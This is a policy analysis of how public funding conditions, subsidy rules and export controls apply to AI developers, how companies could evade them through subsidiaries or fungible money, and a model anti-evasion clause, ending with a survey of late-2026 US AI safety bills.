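Most AI services fall outside both the WTO agreement and American countervailing duties, because these rules protect trade in goods. The WTO's agreement on services only commits its members to negotiate about subsidies, and they have not agreed on any limits. If a foreign government paid half the cost of training a chatbot, American developers could not get a countervailing duty on subscriptions to it, though they could seek one on subsidised servers, robots or chips. A subsidy for computing could matter if a manufacturer used the computing to make an exported product,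 but computing would usually be a small part of the product's cost.

### Foreign subsidies in the EU

The EU closed much of this gap for its own market with the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023. The regulation covers support from non-EU governments to companies doing business in the EU, including those that sell services, whereas state aid rules cover only support from EU countries. Under it, the Commission can impose conditions on a company, block a takeover or prevent the award of a public contract.

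The Commission first decides whether a foreign subsidy strengthens a company's position in the EU, then whether it harms competition there. Under its January 2026 guidelines, it generally presumes that a subsidy aimed at business in the EU strengthens the company's position there. For other foreign subsidies, it examines the risk that the company will use the money in the EU, or use its own money there because the subsidy has paid for something else. The factors include who owns the company and how closely its parts are linked, according to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*.

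Research funding is the most important example for AI. According to Chambers' *The FSR Playbook*, the first group includes support for research outside the EU that benefits a company's business inside it. A developer can train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a foreign grant for training could fall into this group even if the developer spent all of it at home. That reading seems right, because European customers use the model the grant paid for.

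Companies must notify the Commission of large deals and wait for its decision. Mondaq's *Fit For Purpose, But Not Frictionless* (2026) sets out the thresholds:

| | Mergers and takeovers | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An EU company involved has at least €500 million of EU turnover | The contract is worth at least €250 million |
| Foreign public money over three years | More than €50 million | At least €4 million from one non-EU country |
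| Whose money counts | The companies in the deal | The bidder and its main subcontractors and suppliers |

The foreign money includes ordinary sales to governments, even at market prices, so a company may have to notify without having received any subsidy. Suppose an American integrator bids for a €300 million contract to build an AI system for a European health ministry, and OpenAI's model accounts for a quarter of the price. OpenAI would be a main supplier, because the regulation includes any supplier that provides a key part of the contract or more than 20% of the contract's value. The US military committed about $5.5 million to OpenAI under the two agreements described earlier, or about €4.7 million at $1.17 to the euro. Those agreements alone would probably require a notification, even if the integrator had never worked for a government.

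A bidder has to report money received by its subsidiaries and parent companies, but not by its sister companies. The Commission may still investigate subsidies to sister companies, because one part of a group can support another, according to Skadden's *Navigating the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026). A group therefore gains little by having a sister company receive its foreign subsidies, except that the Commission has to find them itself.

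The regulation could cover Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, since Canada is funding Cohere's computing and plans to buy shares in the company. Aleph Alpha's turnover is far below €500 million, so the companies would not have to notify the merger under the ordinary thresholds. But the Commission can demand notification of a smaller deal if it suspects foreign subsidies are distorting the deal. The share purchase would be harder to challenge than Canada's C$240 million contribution, because private investors are buying shares in the same funding round.

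No published decision under the regulation appears to have concerned an AI developer or cloud provider by early December 2026. The prominent actions of late 2025 involved Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and the shopping site Temu, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Guidelines on the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026). In its first review, published in July 2026, the Commission judged the regulation "fit for purpose", though it had intervened in few of the many notified deals. It accepted that the paperwork was burdensome and promised simpler procedures, which it expects to adopt in 2027.

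## Ownership tests and clauses against evasion

A funding condition or ban must define whom it covers, and a company can set up a new subsidiary within days to try to avoid it. EU state aid law deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. Other rules depend on the size of a shareholding, influence over decisions, or the purpose of a deal, and companies can get around each of them.

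### Ownership thresholds

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them American technology. Zhipu, the Beijing model developer, has been on the list since January 2025. The restrictions used to apply only to the listed company, so a legally separate foreign subsidiary escaped them until the department listed it too. The department wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could create new foreign companies to evade the restrictions, and that it had to keep publishing rules to add them.

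The department responded in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company "owned 50 percent or more by one or more listed entities". Stakes held by different listed entities are added together. In the department's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%, so the rule covers C. It also covers Company D, which is half owned by C, although the listed companies' combined economic share of D is 25%.

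Owners can avoid the rule by selling a few shares. If the first owner cut its stake in C to 34%, neither C nor D would fall under the rule. The listed companies could keep their board seats and management rights, because the rule depends on ownership, not control, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out. The rule also doesn't cover US companies, even those with a listed majority owner. The department treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a warning sign that the exporter has to investigate.

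The Commerce Department suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. On 9 November 2026, when the suspension was due to end, the department extended it to 10 January 2027. The Treasury's older 50% rule for sanctioned people and companies, which the department copied, still applies.

The CHIPS Act programme uses a lower threshold. Recipients of its chip-factory subsidies may not pass the money to a "foreign entity of concern". The term includes any company in which the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea holds at least 25% of the votes, board seats or shares. Stakes held by people and companies based in those countries also count, and officials add them together.

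The Commerce Department's rule counts board seats, which closes one gap, but a Chinese state fund could still hold 24% of a company and control its technology through a supply contract. Under the regulation's text, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, a Chinese citizen living in Singapore does not count towards the 25% threshold, because a person must be located in China as well as being a citizen or resident of it.

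The same programme defines the recipient's own group separately. For ten years after an award, the recipient and its "affiliated group" may not substantially expand chip manufacturing in those countries. The definition comes from tax law, which generally requires 80% ownership. A factory company 70% owned by the recipient would therefore be outside the group, although the recipient's own investment in the expansion might still break the rule. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the department can extend the limits on joint research and technology licensing to any company under common control.

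### Control without a majority

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, generally excludes companies controlled by non-eligible countries or their nationals. *Ownership control assessment* (Tsocheva, 2023), a tutorial for applicants, defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over strategic decisions such as the budget, investments and senior appointments, whether or not anyone has used that influence. Officials trace ownership through every layer to the people at the top, and they check subcontractors as well as grant recipients. Wording quoted by Vinnova (2025), Sweden's innovation agency, allows Horizon Europe, the EU's main civilian research programme, to exclude foreign-controlled companies in exceptional cases.

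Suppose European founders own 80% of an AI developer, and an American fund owns 20% and can block the annual budget. The fund's stake is below both a 50% and a 25% ownership threshold. Under the EU test, its veto gives it shared control, so the developer can take part only with a guarantee that its own government has approved. American small-business rules are more lenient about vetoes. Crowell & Moring's *SBA’s OHA Further Defines Extraordinary Action in SDVOSB Appeal* discusses a change, in effect since January 2025, under which a minority investor no longer counts as controlling a company merely because it can block certain extraordinary steps, such as a merger.

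An American company can get round the EU ownership test by waiting until a project ends before buying the developer. The developer has to meet the conditions only from its application to the end of the project, and during that time it must report any change of control immediately. If Aleph Alpha were in the middle of such a project, it would have to report its merger with Cohere, whose shareholders will own 90% of the merged company, and would probably need a guarantee to stay in the project.

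### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 bans AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The ban also covers AI from any company "owned by, funded by, or supported by High Flyer", or in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. The Pentagon must remove such AI from its systems, and the ban applies to contractors only in their work on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical functions.

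The 20% threshold adds little, because "funded by" has no minimum. If High Flyer bought 5% of a start-up's new shares, it would be funding the start-up. The threshold matters mainly when High Flyer buys existing shares from another investor, since the start-up then receives no money.

Congress also banned "successor" AI, but the natural reading covers a successor only if DeepSeek or a High Flyer company developed it. On that reading, if DeepSeek's engineers left and founded a company with unrelated investors, the ban would not cover its models.

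Copies are harder to classify. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an American start-up could adjust a DeepSeek model and sell it under a new name. A contractor that used it, perhaps without knowing its origin, would still be using AI that DeepSeek had largely developed. Freshfields advises that compliance requires investigating a model's origins as well as its ownership. If the start-up instead trained its own model on the answers of DeepSeek's models, it would have a much stronger argument that it was the developer.

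The ban does not automatically apply to other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba. The defence secretary only has to consider banning AI from companies that are based in China or appear on certain US government lists.

### Who really does the work

US agencies reserve some contracts for small businesses, which gives a large company a reason to use a small one as a front. The Small Business Administration (SBA) has an "ostensible subcontractor" rule against this. The small company must do the contract's "primary and vital" work itself and must not be "unusually reliant" on a subcontractor that is not a small business. If the small company breaks the rule, the SBA treats the two companies as affiliates and adds their sizes together, but only for that contract, according to SmallGovCon's *GovCon FAQs*. Their combined size is often too large to qualify.

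In one case, a company called Warrior won a contract to deliver and maintain oxygen equipment, and relied on its subcontractor for equipment, facilities and finance. The SBA found that the subcontractor would do the main work. Warrior pointed to a document promising that it would do most of the work itself, but the SBA's appeals office assessed the arrangement as it stood on the day Warrior submitted its proposal, according to PubKGroup.

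Other cases depend on smaller differences. SmallGovCon's *COFC*, about a 2025 court decision on a construction contract, notes that businesses have no clear measure of how much reliance on a subcontractor is too much. One strong defence is to show that they comply with the SBA's separate limits on subcontracting. A bidder for an Army contract defeated a challenge this way, according to the National Law Review. For most services, the limit lets a small company pay up to half of what it receives to companies that are not similarly small, so a large company that takes 49% of the money has a good chance of staying within the rules.

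Suppose a ten-person firm wins a reserved contract for an AI assistant, and the developer hosts the model, sets it up and answers the agency's support calls. The firm would probably fail the test. It would be much safer building the assistant itself and buying only model access. The rule is easier to apply than a test of motive because officials don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. But when the small firm fails, it loses the contract and the developer takes on no obligations.

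### What a deal is for

Tax law has the most developed tests of purpose. In the 1920s Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that her company owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within a week. This transferred the shares to her, and she sold them immediately. Each step followed the wording of the tax code, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that she owed tax as if she had received a dividend, because the second company had no business purpose.

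Congress put the resulting "economic substance" doctrine into the tax code in 2010. When the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A taxpayer who fails either test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

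The step-transaction doctrine lets a court treat several steps as one. Courts use three versions of it:

1. Was the taxpayer already bound to take the later steps when it took the first one?
2. Did the taxpayer intend all the steps from the start as a way to reach one result?
3. Would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

Suppose a developer is barred from releasing untested models. It moves an untested model to a new company on 1 March, the new company releases it on 3 March, and the two companies merge on 30 March. Under the second or third version, a court would treat these steps as a single release by the developer.

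A company can defeat these tests if it has a real business reason for each step, such as raising money from investors who want to back only one product. The doctrines also belong to tax law, so a contracting officer cannot count on a judge applying them to a grant or purchase. A government that wants this protection should write it into the agreement.

### Money that frees other money

None of these tests addresses fungibility, where public money for one purpose frees the company's own money for another. Suppose a developer plans to spend $300 million on safety research and $700 million on training its next model. The government gives it $100 million for safety research. The developer cuts its own safety budget to $200 million and raises its training budget to $800 million. It has spent every public dollar on safety research, but the grant has let it spend an extra $100 million on training.

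Governments use four main remedies:

- **Separate accounts** show which invoices the public money paid. They would show nothing wrong in this example.
- **Spending commitments** would oblige the developer to keep spending $300 million of its own on safety research, so the total would rise to $400 million. The weak point is the baseline. A developer that had already planned to raise its own spending to $400 million could keep the commitment and still move $100 million to training.
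- **Company-wide conditions** apply to what the company does, whichever money pays for it.
- **Repayment** makes breaking the condition expensive.

The CHIPS Act programme restricts both how recipients spend their awards and what they do with their own money. A recipient may not use its award to buy goods or services from a foreign entity of concern, but it can buy them with its own money. The ten-year limit on expansion in China applies whatever the source of the money. Company-wide conditions on speech can violate the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on HIV funding showed, but a duty to have a product tested is easier to defend because it regulates conduct.

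The threat of repayment deters a company only if the government is likely to find the breach. Under the CHIPS rules, the government can recover the full award. But for a developer with $100 million at stake and a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $20 million, so a breach worth $50 million would still be profitable. The total penalty would have to exceed $250 million to make it unprofitable. Governments also give up their rights in negotiations, as the US did when it dropped its claims on Intel's earlier grants in exchange for shares.

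The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of certain provisions of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026) explain what counts as evidence, under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, that a company will keep money freed by a foreign subsidy out of its EU business. An internal policy is generally not enough, because the company can change it at any time. Better evidence would be a binding agreement with outsiders, laws that keep the accounts of two businesses separate, or other shareholders who would lose if the money moved.

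The Commission also accepts that some subsidies free up no money for other uses, because the company would not otherwise have undertaken the project. In the example above, a developer that had planned no safety research would have no safety budget to cut. The principle is sound, but applying it depends on knowing what the company would have done without the money, and the company knows far more about that than the government does.

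### A model clause

Suppose a government gives a developer $100 million towards a data centre. In return, the developer must let outside experts test each of its most capable models before release. The government could draft a clause against evasion by combining parts of the rules above.

| Part | Possible wording | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The conditions bind the developer, any company it controls and any company that controls it. Control means holding half the shares or votes, or being able to decide or block the budget, senior appointments or business plan. | The 50% rules and the EU control test |
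| Indirect benefit | Nobody may spend this programme's money on a developer's models, through any intermediary, unless that developer has accepted the conditions. | Exclusion orders |
| Successors | The developer may not transfer or license its model weights outside the group, except for hosting, unless the new holder accepts the conditions. Steps in one plan count as one transaction. | The defence act and tax law |
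| Knowledge | The developer answers for its own group whatever it knew. Others answer if they knew of a breach or deliberately avoided finding out. | Export and CHIPS rules |
| Reporting | The developer reports a change of control within five business days and an untested release within one. | The EU control test |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect ownership records, accounts and release logs each year. | Prototype agreements |
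| Remedy | The government may stop payments, recover the full sum with interest and bar the group from new awards for three years. The conditions last ten years, even if the developer repays early. | CHIPS rules and debarment |

A contract binds only those who sign it, so the government would have to require the developer's parent company and main subsidiaries to sign before it paid, and require the developer to promise that later subsidiaries would sign too.

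The threshold for control is deliberately high. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, so a 25% threshold would have imposed every condition on Microsoft as well.

The knowledge standard is split because the companies know different things. The Affiliates Rule holds exporters strictly liable, so not knowing who owns a customer is no defence. The CHIPS limit on technology sharing applies only if the recipient acts "knowingly", which includes being aware that a circumstance is highly probable and wilfully avoiding the facts. Strict liability is fair for a developer's own subsidiaries but would be harsh for a reseller that cannot see the contracts further down the chain.

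### Four attempts to escape it

Suppose a developer forms a subsidiary to release an untested model. The clause covers the subsidiary if the developer owns at least half of it or controls its budget. The developer could instead sell 60% of the subsidiary to friendly investors and keep its influence through a supply contract. Officials would then need internal documents to prove control. They could more easily challenge the subsidiary's use of the model's weights, because the developer is not allowed to license them to a company that has not accepted the conditions.

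**A sale through a cloud platform.** A developer that has accepted the grant conditions can't escape the testing condition by releasing its model only through a cloud provider, because the condition applies to every release. It is harder to cover a developer that never took the grant but whose model a university buys through AWS with money from the same programme. The university would have to check a public list of developers that had accepted the conditions, which is far easier than tracing private contracts.

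The Commerce Department took a similar approach to cloud computing in November 2026. Its rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Access through an intermediary counts, and the department expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A cloud provider can make these checks because it knows its customers. The model clause would still miss public money that a cloud provider received as general revenue and then paid to the developer.

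In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, including two of its founders. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which remained a separate company, so an ownership test would not have covered the deal. Britain's competition authority ruled that the deal was a merger because the team and its know-how amounted to a business, but cleared it.

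Under the model clause, the licence would require Microsoft to accept the conditions. The clause would not cover engineers who left without a licence and trained a new model from scratch. This exclusion is probably right, since people should be able to change jobs without being bound by their old employer's obligations.

The developer could swap public for private money by spending the grant on the data centre, as agreed, and using its own money to train and release an untested model. A condition limited to the data centre would not cover that release, but the model clause applies to releases by the whole group. The developer might also borrow $100 million privately, repay the grant and declare itself free of the conditions. The ten-year term prevents this, though a government could reasonably let a company leave early if it repaid with interest and gave a year's notice.

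### What stricter clauses cost

The EU control test requires a lot of paperwork. *Annex 6 to the Submission form* (2023), a copy of the EU declaration from the Dutch government agency RVO, requires governance documents from every intermediate company that directly or indirectly holds at least 5% of the applicant. A start-up with several investment funds as owners could easily have ten such companies. There could be up to 20 at each level of ownership, or 60 across three levels, though few applicants would have that many.

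The Commerce Department estimated that the main part of the Affiliates Rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year. That estimate excludes most of the work, which is checking the owners of customers that turn out to need no licence. The government's screening list would no longer be complete, so exporters would have to research ownership themselves or pay a company to do it.

Some rules extend to business relationships unrelated to the product. The 2025 defence act bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company whose lobbyist also lobbies for a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Blank Rome's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban* (2026). A contractor therefore has to ask its lobbyists about their other clients.

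Suppliers with small government sales may leave the market. Suppose a cloud provider sells $2 million of a developer's models to publicly funded universities and keeps 16%, or $320,000. If the checks required by strict clauses cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the provider is left with $20,000 and has little reason to continue. Large providers can spread the same cost over more sales, so strict clauses tend to leave a government with fewer, larger suppliers.

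Exceptions, such as the guarantees the EU accepts and the waivers the defence act allows, reduce these burdens, but a well-connected company can use them to avoid the rules. A less burdensome approach is to put the strict duties on the developer and its group, and ask intermediaries only to check a list, keep records and report what they know.

### The AI safety bills of late 2026

The three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress rely on regulation instead of funding conditions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

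| Proposal | Main method |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations assess developers, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for harm their models do to others |

The remedies that Hashim and colleagues describe do not include losing public money. The July version of FRONTIER also relied on direct powers. The commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would also rely on direct powers, requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

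This approach avoids many of the problems with funding conditions, because the duties would apply even to a developer that took no public money. Developers could still use new companies to evade the duties, so each law would need a definition of "developer" that covers a subsidiary or a company that has taken over the staff and the weights.

One bill comes closer to a funding condition. As described by the American Action Forum, a think tank, it would make agencies enforce technical standards in all federal AI purchases. The standards would apply only to what the government buys, so a developer could meet them in its government product while behaving differently elsewhere. GSA's AI clause, already in force, has a similar limit, since it requires a report when someone weakens the safety guardrails of a model that an agency is using.

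The main international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf. It lets each country decide how to deal with other private developers and does not make public funding depend on their safety practices.

A government that wanted such a condition could start with its own purchases, where agencies have more freedom to set terms. For US grants, Congress would probably have to write the condition into law.
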